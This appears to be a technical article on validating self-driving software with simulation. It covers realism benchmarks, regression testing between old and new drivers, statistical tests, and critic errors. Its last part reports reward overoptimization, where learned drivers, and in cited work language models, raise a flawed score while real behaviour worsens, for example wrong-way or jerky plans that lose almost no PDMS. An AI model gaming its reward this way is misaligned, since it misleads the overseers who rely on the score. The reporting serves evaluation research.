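The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark, measures how closely simulated road users resemble recorded ones. A traffic model receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. Software sorts the results into ranges for speed, acceleration, distance to other objects and so on, then estimates how likely the model was to produce what really happened. If a recorded van was going at 12 to 13 metres a second, and 8 of the 32 simulations put it in that range, the estimated probability is about 25%. The benchmark combines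 many such estimates into one score.

Simulated road users that move at random score 0.155 for realism, and ones that hold their speed and direction score 0.287. Peng and colleagues' larger model scored 0.549 after imitation learning and 0.608 after reinforcement learning. Nearly all the gain came from more realistic behavior in collisions and in staying on the road. Turning speed became slightly less realistic, and its score fell from 0.502 to 0.455.

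The recording itself scores 0.722, which serves as the upper bound. Replayed traffic therefore gets the highest possible realism score, even though it drives into a car that brakes early. The benchmark has this weakness because it scores traffic on how closely it resembles what people did in the original scene and can't measure what they would have done if the car had driven differently.

Peng and colleagues also asked whether simulated traffic can be used to tell good planners from bad ones, which is closer to what a company needs when it chooses between an old driver and a candidate fix. They built 64 simple planners of varying quality and ranked them in each kind of simulated traffic. They couldn't run all 64 on real roads, so they treated the ranking from replayed traffic as correct.

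The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With the larger traffic model, reinforcement learning raised the rank correlation with replay from 0.845 to 0.866. But the learned traffic models' rankings were closer to one another, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, than any of them were to replay's. Their estimates of a planner's total reward differed from replay's by about 10 points, but mostly differed from each other by less than 1 point. Either the learned models share an error or replay is a poor stand-in for the truth, and the earlier braking example suggests that replay's inaccuracy explains at least part of the gap.

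### Comparing a road run with its simulated copy

Waabi, a Canadian self-driving truck company, compares individual drives instead of overall statistics. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), argues in *Simulator realism* that overall statistics can match for the wrong reasons. A simulated truck may brake hard because it sees pedestrians who aren't there, and a real one may do so just as often because it mistakes shredded tyres for obstacles.

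Waabi records a real truck on a highway, copies one moment of the drive into its simulator and lets the same software release drive on from there. TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* puts each run at about 20 seconds and their number at many thousands. Waabi then compares the real and simulated paths:

Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

In March 2025 Waabi announced a score of 99.7%. Urtasun told TTNews that when a truck drives 30 metres, the simulator can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. Tech Brew (2025) confirms that the real half of each pair came from public roads, not a test track.

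Waabi measured this itself, and neither the blog post nor the press reports mention an outside check. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Waabi's rival Wayve, said the result was strong but its significance was unclear without technical details. One missing detail is what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance driven, as the 30-metre example implies, a truck that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds could end up 1.8 metres from its simulated copy. An error of that size hardly matters along the road, but sideways it is about half a lane.

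Waabi also calls the score an average, which can hide rare failures. If 99 runs match at 99.9% and one at 80%, the average is still 99.7%. The bad run might be one where the real truck braked for a hazard and the simulated truck did not. Urtasun gives separate scores for five manoeuvres, mostly lane changes, and they average 99.4%. Long stretches of straight highway are presumably easier to match, so the overall score depends on how many of them Waabi included.

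Even a perfect score would leave the evidence for a candidate fix incomplete. A paired run compares the simulator with the road for software that has already driven there. A corrected driver is supposed to act differently, and once it does, the real recording can no longer show what would have happened next.

Waabi's *mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of av safety* describes another method, which removes some of the uncertainty by driving a real truck on a track while software adds simulated road users to its camera and lidar data. The truck's brakes, tyres and computer are real, so nobody has to simulate them, and a new driver can face a dangerous cut-in without a real vehicle to hit. The simulated road users may still behave or look wrong.

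In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) paired real drives with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes under the same driver, at 138 intersections and on 75 curved roads. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it was from the centre of its lane. The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for both measures.

They used this to get more out of a few real drives. If F is the real measurement and G the simulated one, their estimate of average real performance is

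average of (F − βG) over the paired drives + β × average of G over extra simulations

The first part measures how far off the simulator tends to be, and the second adds many scenes that need no real drive. The number β is larger when the simulator predicts reality better. At the intersections, 781 extra simulations made the 138 real drives about as informative as 807 real drives.

The method gains almost nothing from a simulator that predicts poorly. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in walking speed was only 0.07. The extra simulations were close to useless until the researchers trained a model to correct them.

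The driving result has limits too. Some scenes are more crowded than others, both in simulation and on the road, and this alone would produce much of the correlation for closest distance. Luo and colleagues used a single driver, so they did not test whether the simulator would show a difference between an old driver and a new one. They also say that the method, which estimates averages, may miss rare, safety-critical failures, which are most of what a critic flags.

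### How often the verdicts agree

For a release decision, it matters less whether two paths match to the centimetre than whether a driver that passes in simulation also passes on the road. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests both ways:

| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 960 | 20 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 10 | 10 |

In this invented example, the simulated and real results agree in 97% of the tests, but the simulator missed 20 of the 30 real failures. Real figures are hard to find. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 directly compared simulation with reality, and 107 measured how well the sensor data or perception matched. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 reported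 pass rates or how often a person had to take over.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call the 20 cases in the top right false confidence and the 10 in the bottom left false alarms. They want researchers to publish the whole table because a simulator can reduce one error by increasing the other. They also warn that repeating a simulation removes only random variation. More rollouts won't correct a simulated van that always reacts too quickly.

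Tests on recorded driving, which take fewer resources, have the same difficulty. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared scores from recordings with driving in simulation and on real roads. On the road, a plain measure of error in the driver's commands predicted driving quality better than the paper's own refined version. The paper attributes this to a larger difference between recorded tests and road tests in everyday driving.

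### Eight drivers on two benchmarks

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues tested whether a good PDMS, NAVSIM's open-loop driving score, predicts good closed-loop driving. They measured closed-loop driving with Bench2Drive, the set of CARLA routes that CriticVLA drove. Its driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each fault. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (× 0.6) and runs a red light (× 0.7) scores 42 out of 100.

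The researchers didn't run any drivers themselves. They collected published results for 15 and found complete figures on both benchmarks for eight.

| Driver | PDMS | No at-fault collision | Progress | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
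| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between PDMS and the closed-loop score is 0.90. The correlation is 0.83 for the progress sub-score alone and 0.45 for the collision sub-score. The product of the collision, drivable-area and progress scores predicts the closed-loop ranking as well as the full PDMS. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between displacement error and closed-loop results in a partly different set of seven drivers.

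Seven of the eight drivers have collision scores within 0.8 points of each other, which leaves little to rank, so the low correlation for collisions doesn't mean that avoiding them is unimportant. The eighth, SafeDrive, has the best collision score but came third on PDMS and only fifth in closed-loop driving. Without SafeDrive, the correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.67 for collisions and from 0.90 to 0.96 for PDMS.

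Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to excessive caution. A car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses few points in NAVSIM, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. This explanation is plausible in general but fits SafeDrive poorly. They say the version of the driving score they used reports slowness separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two drivers that overtook it in the closed-loop ranking. Chance may have contributed, since the same driver's closed-loop score varies by about 5 points between runs and SafeDrive finished only 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

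With only eight drivers, the results establish little more than that the two scores tend to rise together. By a standard approximation, the true correlation behind the 0.90 could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98, and the one behind the 0.45 anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The data can't show with confidence that progress is a better predictor than collisions. The drivers also differ in their sensors, size and training data, and Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the drivers changed between the two benchmarks.

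A company usually compares a driver with a slightly retrained version of itself. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures are related by a regular curve within one family of models, but not across families. Open-loop scores may therefore be a better guide to a candidate fix than these eight drivers suggest. But the differences between versions will also be smaller. The eight drivers' PDMS scores span 10 points, while RefineDrive gained half a point from its corrections, which would be too small to detect in a comparison this noisy.

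Both benchmarks are also artificial. NAVSIM uses real images but replays the recorded traffic, while Bench2Drive's traffic reacts to the driver but exists only in the CARLA simulator. The study didn't test any of the eight drivers in a real car, so the 0.90 measures how well one artificial test predicts another.

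## Checking that a fix has not broken something else

Suppose a candidate fix passes its simulated tests, and the new driver brakes a second earlier when a vehicle cuts across three lanes. It may also brake for every lorry that wobbles in its lane. A regression is a situation that the old driver handled and the new one does not. Regressions can turn up anywhere, so engineers need far more scenarios to look for them than to test the fix itself. Waymo's posts give no counts of regressions. The measurements below come from published research, and the worked examples are invented.

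### Why one correction changes other driving

A neural network uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in many situations, so it has no separate part for cut-ins that engineers could adjust alone.

In a toy example, a driving model multiplies a neighbouring vehicle's sideways speed by 0.6 and brakes if the result is above 1. A vehicle that cuts in at 1.5 metres a second gives 0.9, so the car doesn't brake. Retraining raises the weight to 0.8, which gives 1.2, and the car brakes as it should. But a lorry wobbling at 1.3 metres a second now gives 1.04 instead of 0.78, so the car brakes for that too. A real driving model has too many weights for anyone to work out such side effects by reading them.

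Retraining can also cause regressions by chance. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same image classifier twice on the same photographs. The two versions had almost the same error rate, 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of the test images the new version was wrong where the old one had been right. Yan and colleagues call these errors negative flips. The new version also corrected the old one's errors on 6.39% of the images. Negative flips still occurred when the new version started from the old one's weights, as it might when a company retrains a driving model.

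The rate for driving could be quite different, but it still makes sense to retrain the old driver once without the correction to see how many regressions retraining alone causes.

An average score hides regressions because it shows only the gains minus the losses. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared several drivers on *World Engine*'s 288 difficult scenes before and after further training. One driver, NoRD, gained an average of 8.7 points out of 100 after reinforcement learning. It did better in 134 scenes but worse in 83.

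A combined score can also hide a loss in one of its measures. When Sun and colleagues used PDMS as the reward for RefineDrive, the total score rose but the collision score fell by half a point, equivalent to about 60 more collisions across NAVSIM's roughly 12,000 test scenes.

### Running both drivers on the same scenarios

To find regressions, engineers choose a list of scenarios before they see any results. The list should include the flagged event and variations of it, scenarios that exposed faults fixed earlier, and a large sample of ordinary driving. It should also include situations that resemble the event but call for a different response, such as the wobbling lorry.

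The old and new drivers should then run through every scenario in closed loop, from the same starting point. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a driver that got worse in closed-loop tests after training on recordings. Closed-loop training then lowered its pedestrian collision rate to 12.3%, below its rate before either kind of training.

Engineers also have to test the version they intend to release, because later training can undo an earlier gain. In *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added high-scoring plans to a driver's imitation data, which raised its PDMS from 86.4 to 87.2. After reinforcement learning, the driver trained with the extra plans scored 85.8 and the one trained without them scored 90.3.

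The critic and a set of fixed rules judge every rollout without any information about which driver produced it. Both drivers need the same version of the critic, because otherwise a change in the critic could look like a change in the driving. Each scenario then has one of four outcomes, which *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) lists for image classifiers: both drivers are right, both are wrong, only the new one is right, or only the old one is right.

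People review the scenarios that only the old driver passed. They also review any rollout on which the critic and the rules give different results, since either could be wrong. For example, the rules may penalise a sensible move around a stopped truck, or the critic may miss a red-light violation.

### Forty fixed and twenty broken

Suppose the old driver fails 120 of 10,000 scenarios, the new one fails 100, and 80 of the failures are the same.

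| | New driver passes | New driver fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old driver passes** | 9,860 | 20 |
| **Old driver fails** | 40 | 80 |

The new driver has fixed 40 scenarios and broken 20. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, shows whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the 60 scenarios whose result changed. If neither driver were better, each of these would be as likely to be a fix as a regression, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

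(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01), so the improvement is probably real. Using the same scenarios for both drivers makes the improvement much easier to detect. If each driver had run on its own random set of 10,000 scenarios and they had failed 120 and 100, the p-value would be about 0.18, because one set might have been harder.

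A real improvement can still include 20 regressions, and the failure totals don't show how many there are. A new driver would also fail 100 scenarios if it fixed 20 and broke none, or if it fixed 110 and broke 90. The test statistic would be 20 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Engineers therefore have to explain each of the 20 regressions. If 15 of them involve lorries in the next lane, those 15 probably share one fault, and more training examples with lorries may fix it.

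McNemar's test also assumes that the scenarios are independent, but 500 variations of one cut-in are not independent. Zhu and colleagues have a similar problem because some of their scenes come from the same drive, so they resample whole driving logs. They draw logs at random, with repeats, and recalculate the average difference between the two drivers, repeating this process 2,000 times. If the middle 95% of the results includes zero, the difference may be due to chance.

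### Close calls and near failures

Simulated traffic often has a random element, so the same driver can pass a scenario once and fail it the next time. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 scenarios are close calls that the old driver fails 10% of the time. If engineers run it through them twice, the number it passes the first time and fails the second will be about

200 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18

Another 18 will go the other way. Comparing the old driver with itself would therefore show 18 fixes and 18 regressions, so nearly all of the 20 regressions in the example could be noise. Engineers can measure the noise by making this comparison.

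Engineers can rerun each apparent regression, say 50 times with each driver. They should leave out the original run, because they picked the scenario based on that run's result. If the old driver fails 5 of the 50 new runs and the new driver fails 20, the regression is almost certainly real, even though both drivers usually pass.

A driver can also get closer to failing without failing. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) finds that an updated classifier can lose robustness on some examples, as well as misclassify others that the old one got right. In driving, the old driver might cope with a vehicle that cuts in 12 metres ahead, while the new one needs 13. Both would pass a test at 14 metres, so engineers have to vary the distance to find where each driver starts to fail.

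### How serious the failures are

Counting failures gives a needless hesitation the same weight as hitting a pedestrian. Suppose all 40 fixes removed hesitations, while the 20 regressions are 18 hesitations and 2 collisions. If a hesitation counts as 1 and a collision as 100, the fixes remove 40 points of harm and the regressions add 218, so the new driver does more harm even though it fails less often.

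With a weight of 5 for collisions, the regressions add only 28 points and the new driver scores better. The result depends on a judgement about how bad a collision is, and here also on just two events. Listing severe regressions separately is therefore safer than letting many small improvements outweigh them.

A fix may also harm someone else. For example, a car could avoid a collision by forcing another vehicle off the road. *CounterPlay* (2026) trains drivers on successful retries of tasks they failed, but keeps a retry only if it doesn't cause another vehicle to have a new collision or to collide sooner than before.

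### Two hundred checks at once

Engineers usually want to know more than the total number of failures. They may check 200 measures, such as braking in rain, gaps to cyclists and speed near schools. If the test on each measure has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 10 of the 200 will show a change even when the driver hasn't changed.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a measure counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.00025. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Zhu and colleagues applied it to groups of up to 42 tests, and still counted measures that they left out of their published tables. Dropping the uninteresting tests from the count would have made the remaining results look more convincing than they were.

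Strict thresholds also hide real regressions. If a driver newly fails 9 scenarios with cyclists and fixes 1, McNemar's statistic is 6.4, with a p-value of about 0.01. That is far above a threshold of 0.00025, but engineers should not ignore it. It is better to treat all the alarms as provisional and repeat those tests on new scenarios. Of 10 false alarms, an average of only 0.5 would recur in a second test at the 5% level, while a real regression would usually show up again.

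### Testing a fix on the events that prompted it

Testing a fix on the flagged events makes it look better than it is. One reason is that the new driver trained on those clips and may have memorized them.

Chance can also make a fix look effective. Suppose a driver has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 scenarios. It fails about 100 of them, and engineers collect these as a test set. If they run the same driver on that set, it fails only about 10. About 90% of the failures seem to be fixed, although nobody has changed the driver.

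Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing 658 scenes that an early driver had failed in all five runs. A scene with a 10% chance of failure would fail all five only once in 100,000 times. The driver trained with their full method passed 440 of these scenes, and one trained with standard reinforcement learning passed 367. The scenes allow a fair comparison of the two methods, but they can't show what later training broke, because the early driver had already failed all of them.

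A test set also becomes less useful each time engineers use it to make a choice. Suppose they try 20 candidate fixes, none of which helps, and chance typically moves a driver's score by about 1 point. The best of the 20 will appear nearly 2 points better than the old driver. Engineers therefore need some scenarios that they don't use for training or for choosing between candidates.

Unlike public benchmarks, a fleet records new driving every week, so engineers can add old test scenarios to the permanent list of known faults and use fresh logs for the final check. They should separate the logs by event rather than by clip, so that a single near miss isn't divided between the training data and the test.

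### What a test without failures proves

If a fault occurs at an average rate of p per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if a test of n miles finds no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

3 / n

This is the rule of three, which also gave the earlier limits for audits and the Shanghai road test. If the simulation is realistic enough, a million simulated miles without a new kind of collision would show that such collisions happen fewer than three times per million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week could still have up to 12 of them a week. To show that the rate is below one in 10 million miles, engineers would need 30 million miles without one.

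The same rule applies to scenarios. *FixDrive* (2025) produced 22 repair scripts for Apollo, an open driving system, and tested them on 269 ordinary simulated scenarios across three maps. The repaired system completed every scenario that Apollo had completed, had no new accidents, and avoided one of the old ones. This result is still compatible with the repairs causing failures in about 1.1% of similar scenarios, or slightly more, since Apollo had already got stuck in a few of the 269.

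### A driving study that counts both sides

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, report both the scenarios that a fix makes safe and those it makes unsafe, which few studies of driving do. They ran an existing driver through 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a public collection of driving logs. It collided or left the road in 244 of them and stayed safe in the other 1,464. They then tried two fixes, both trained on scenarios in which it had driven unsafely.

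One method was conventional reinforcement learning, which changed all the network's weights. For the other, Guan and Li left the original network unchanged and added a branch that can adjust its planned path. Two estimates control when the branch is active. The first, between 0 and 1, is of whether the original network will drive safely from the car's current position. The second is of whether the car can get back to a position that the original network can handle. The branch switches on when the safety estimate falls below 0.3 and the recovery estimate is at least 0.1. It switches off once the safety estimate rises above 0.9.

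| Repair | Fixed, out of 244 | Newly broken, out of 1,464 | Unsafe scenarios afterwards (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the whole network | 111 | 593 | 726 |
| Adding a branch that switches on when needed | 117 | 13 | 140 |

The two repairs look almost equally good on the scenarios the original driver failed. On the full set, retraining tripled the number of unsafe scenarios, while the added branch reduced it by 43%. Guan and Li's abstract gives a 48% reduction, but that is the share of unsafe scenarios fixed and doesn't subtract the 13 new ones.

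The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of retraining, because the retrained driver practised only on the original driver's failures, without the ordinary driving that *World Engine* mixes in. The added branch has side effects too. In theory it never interferes when the original driver is safe, but the estimates can be wrong. It switched on in 5.8% of the originally safe scenarios (about 85), presumably including the 13 that became unsafe.

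One of Guan and Li's examples shows why the count should cover more than collisions. The car was approaching a red light when a vehicle entered its path from the side. The original driver kept slowing down and was hit, while the repaired driver sped up and got past. If a car avoids a collision this way but runs the light, the scenario still counts as fixed when only collisions and road departures are counted. Guan and Li report that compliance with traffic rules barely changed, but they report this only for scenarios the original driver had already handled safely.

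### Training that breaks less

Yan and colleagues tried several ways to reduce negative flips. The most effective one for a single network was focal distillation, which adds a penalty when the new version's outputs differ from the old one's. The penalty for each image is

(1 + 5c) × D

where D measures the difference between the two outputs, and c is 1 if the old version classified the image correctly and 0 if it didn't. The new version is therefore free to change most where the old one was wrong.

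| How the new version was made | Error rate | Newly wrong | Newly right (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Extra weight on images the old version got right | 29.34% | 5.72% | 6.62% |
| The same penalty for all images | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Averaging 16 networks, for both the old and new versions | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% |

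Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips, but also a similar share of the corrections. Much of its benefit here came from making the new version more like the old one. It did better when the new version was a larger network, which could improve more on the old one. Ordinary training then corrected 9.3% of the images and introduced new errors on 4.9%, compared with 6.6% and 2.9% for focal distillation.

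Averaging 16 networks gave the fewest negative flips, but running them all in a car would take 16 times the computing. *ELODI* (2022) aims for a similar benefit by training one network to match the strongest outputs of such a group.

These results are for photographs, each of which has one correct label, and they may not carry over to driving. But engineers could easily apply the idea by making a KL penalty like *World Engine*'s stronger in situations the old driver handled well. Zhang and colleagues filter their training examples more strictly, accepting an alternative plan only if it raises the total score without lowering any of the sub-scores they want to protect. This keeps harmful trade-offs out of the training examples, though it can't prevent side effects in other scenes.

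### When the critic is wrong

So far the example has assumed that every verdict is correct. Suppose instead that the critic wrongly fails 1% of good rollouts and misses 10% of bad ones, and that its errors on the two drivers are independent. It will then report a regression whenever it passes the old driver and fails the new one, including these cases:

Both drivers were good: 9,860 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 98

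Only the new driver was bad: 20 × 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 18

Both drivers were bad: 80 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 7

The critic reports 123 regressions, of which only 18 are real. The same calculation gives 140 reported fixes, of which 36 are real.

| Good rollouts wrongly failed | Reported fixes | Reported regressions | Real regressions among them | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no bad ones missed | 40 | 20 | 20 | 6.67 |
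| 0.1%, with 10% of bad ones missed | 53 | 35 | 18 | 3.7 |
| 1%, with 10% of bad ones missed | 140 | 123 | 18 | 1.2 |

With a 1% false-alarm rate, the critic's errors outnumber the real changes, so its results no longer show that the new driver is better. The false-alarm rate has to be around 0.1% for even half the reported regressions to be real. If a critic were as sensitive to the order of the two paths as DriveCritic, swapping them would change its verdict on 1,800 of 10,000 comparisons.

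Human review removes most of the false reports. The critic reports a change in 263 scenarios. If people take a minute to judge each rollout, they can review both drivers in all of these scenarios in about nine hours. They would then find 18 of the 20 real regressions. They would miss the other two, which are among the thousands of scenarios in which the critic passed the new driver.

The critic's errors on the old and new drivers won't be independent. If it mistakes steam for an obstacle and fails both drivers for not braking, the errors cancel and it reports no regression. A comparison can therefore be more reliable than the critic's individual verdicts. But the errors cancel only where the two drivers behave alike, and a fix is meant to change behaviour. If the critic wrongly treats all early braking as a fault, it will report false regressions wherever the new driver brakes earlier. If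 it misses needless braking, it will pass the new driver every time the car brakes for a wobbling lorry, and people won't review those scenarios.

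## What happens when the driver is trained on the critic's score

If a critic fails to penalize needless braking, a driver that brakes needlessly can pass a regression test. Reinforcement learning on the same critic's score does more harm because it rewards the driver for whatever the critic overrates, and training can't distinguish an undeserved high score from a deserved one. This leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the driving stops improving or gets worse.

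Waymo's critic provides rewards for training, but the company has published no measurements of this effect. The evidence comes from language models, public driving benchmarks and robots.

### How selection favours errors

Suppose a driver proposes 100 plans for a scene. Their true quality varies by about 1 point around the average, and the critic's error also varies by about 1 point, independently of quality. If both follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring plan will typically score 3.5 points above average. Half of that is error, so the plan is only about 1.8 points better than average. A perfect critic would typically have picked a plan 2.5 points better than average.

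This critic would still pick better plans if it had more to choose from, though the real improvement would always be smaller than the rise in score. Driving gets worse only if the critic's errors grow as the driver's behavior becomes less like the driving the critic learned from.

For example, the critic may have learned from logs in which no car crept through a junction at walking pace. It rates creeping highly because nothing comes close to the car. This error does no harm with the old driver, which never creeps. During reinforcement learning, the driver tries creeping, earns a high reward and does it more often. Even excellent precision and recall on the old driver's logs are weak evidence that the critic is accurate on the new driver.

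### The curve from language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied language models at OpenAI. Companies often train these models on the scores of a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people would like an answer. To avoid paying people for a huge number of judgements, they used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the answers with the large one.

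The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. One way they optimized was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the true score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the original model, the same measure of change that *World Engine* penalises. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values, choosing from 10 answers gives a true score of 0.83. Choosing from 150 raises it to 1.0, and choosing from 60,000 lowers it to 0.66. The researchers settled on this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

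For reinforcement learning, the formula was R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), which also rises and then falls. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model from moving too far but did not improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds for driving, a KL penalty limits the damage from a poor critic without improving the critic.

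Larger reward models and more training data both helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. A company would need such a law to work out how many judgements to buy. Direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits this kind of training.

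### Three gaps in a driving score

In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues examined what happens when developers optimize drivers for PDMS, NAVSIM's rule-based score. They compared published drivers before and after optimization and found three ways driving can change with little or no effect on the score.

PDMS has no penalty for some faults, such as driving on the wrong side of the road. To test this, the researchers built 42 pairs of plans. One plan in each pair followed the route. The other had the same speeds but was shifted sideways into a lane for oncoming traffic. Both avoided collisions, stayed on the road and made almost equal progress. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet their average PDMS differed from that of the route-following plans by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers multiplied the score by a check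 on driving direction, the difference rose to about 0.8.

Other behaviour affects the score only when it crosses a threshold. A plan passes the comfort check if its acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed limits, and staying well inside them earns no extra score. Only 0.14% of the plans failed the check. Reinforcement learning raised the peak forward jerk of Plan-R1, a driver tested on nuPlan's recordings, by 18%, but hardly changed the share of its drives that passed. Its overall closed-loop score rose from 0.855 to 0.889.

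NAVSIM also smooths a plan before scoring it, because the simulated car follows the plan through a steering and speed controller. This is reasonable, since a real car also has a controller, but it means a driver can plan jerky motion without losing many points. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, while the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20.

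The researchers tested this by smoothing the plans of another driver, DiffusionDrive v2. The smoothing removed at least 70% of the zigzag in the planned direction and changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01.

| | ReCogDrive-2B, imitation only | ReCogDrive-2B, after reinforcement learning | NoRD, imitation only | NoRD, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
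| EPDMS | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.715 | 0.812 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.982 |
| Zigzag in the plan (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Largest gap between plan and simulated motion (metres) | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

ReCogDrive-2B's PDMS rose, but it kept to its lane less often, drove the wrong way more often and planned paths with three times as much zigzag. Some of the lost lane keeping may be sensible, because the lane-keeping check also penalises a car for going round a stopped truck. Such manoeuvres are less likely to explain the extra zigzag. The model's EPDMS also rose, because gains on other measures outweighed the losses in lane keeping and direction.

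NoRD improved on most measures, so optimizing an incomplete score doesn't always make the unmeasured behaviour worse. NoRD started from a much lower score and had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It also must choose from a fixed list of paths taken from human driving, which may have prevented strange plans, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

The thresholds probably matter less than the jerk example suggests. When the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail comfort check with three gradual ones, DiffusionDrive v2 kept at least 65% of its lead over the earlier version. All the scores in this study are fixed rules, so a company can't prevent overoptimization just by avoiding learned critics. A critic that imitates the rules, like DrivoR's scorer, also misses the problems they miss.

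### Gains that turn into losses

Zhu and colleagues then ran the drivers in closed loop on *World Engine*'s 288 difficult scenes. Each driver made a new plan every half second for four seconds. In one set of runs, a controller smoothed the plans, as in NAVSIM. In the other, which the researchers call playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. In both sets, the traffic moved as recorded.

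| Driver | Change in PDMS with a controller | Change in PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 to 0.798 | 0.688 to 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 to 0.786 | 0.690 to 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 to 0.834 | 0.787 to 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 to 0.648 | 0.516 to 0.672 |
| DrivoR, with a search method called TOAD | 0.843 to 0.916 | 0.761 to 0.854 |

(NoRD's smaller gain of 8.7 points, given earlier, came from a previous playback run.)

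Optimization helped three of the five drivers when they were run with a controller but hurt them with playback. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but increased it from 26 to 111 with playback.

The records of an earlier playback run show how this happened. In 83% of the retrained Qwen-Drive's plans, the car would slow down after the first half second, but the car only carried out that first half second. Each new plan then set a higher speed for the same moment than the previous plan had, by an average of 2.2 metres a second. In one scene, the car sped up from 5 to 17 metres a second and left the road, although its plans repeatedly included slowing down. With a controller, new plans raised the planned speed by an average of only 0.6 metres a second.

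The controller may have masked this habit during training, so that the driver was never penalised for it, though the researchers don't claim to have proved this. When they kept Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed for the full four seconds, switching between the controller and playback hardly changed its score, so the problem seems to depend on repeated replanning.

The results with the controller are probably closer to what a real car would do, because a real car can't jump to its planned position. But a real car's controller will differ from the simulated one. A company that trains a driver with one controller and releases it with another can't assume the improvement will carry over.

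### Searching for plans that a scorer likes

The same problem arises without further training in drivers that search for a high-scoring plan while driving. The more they search, the more likely they are to find a plan the scorer overrates.

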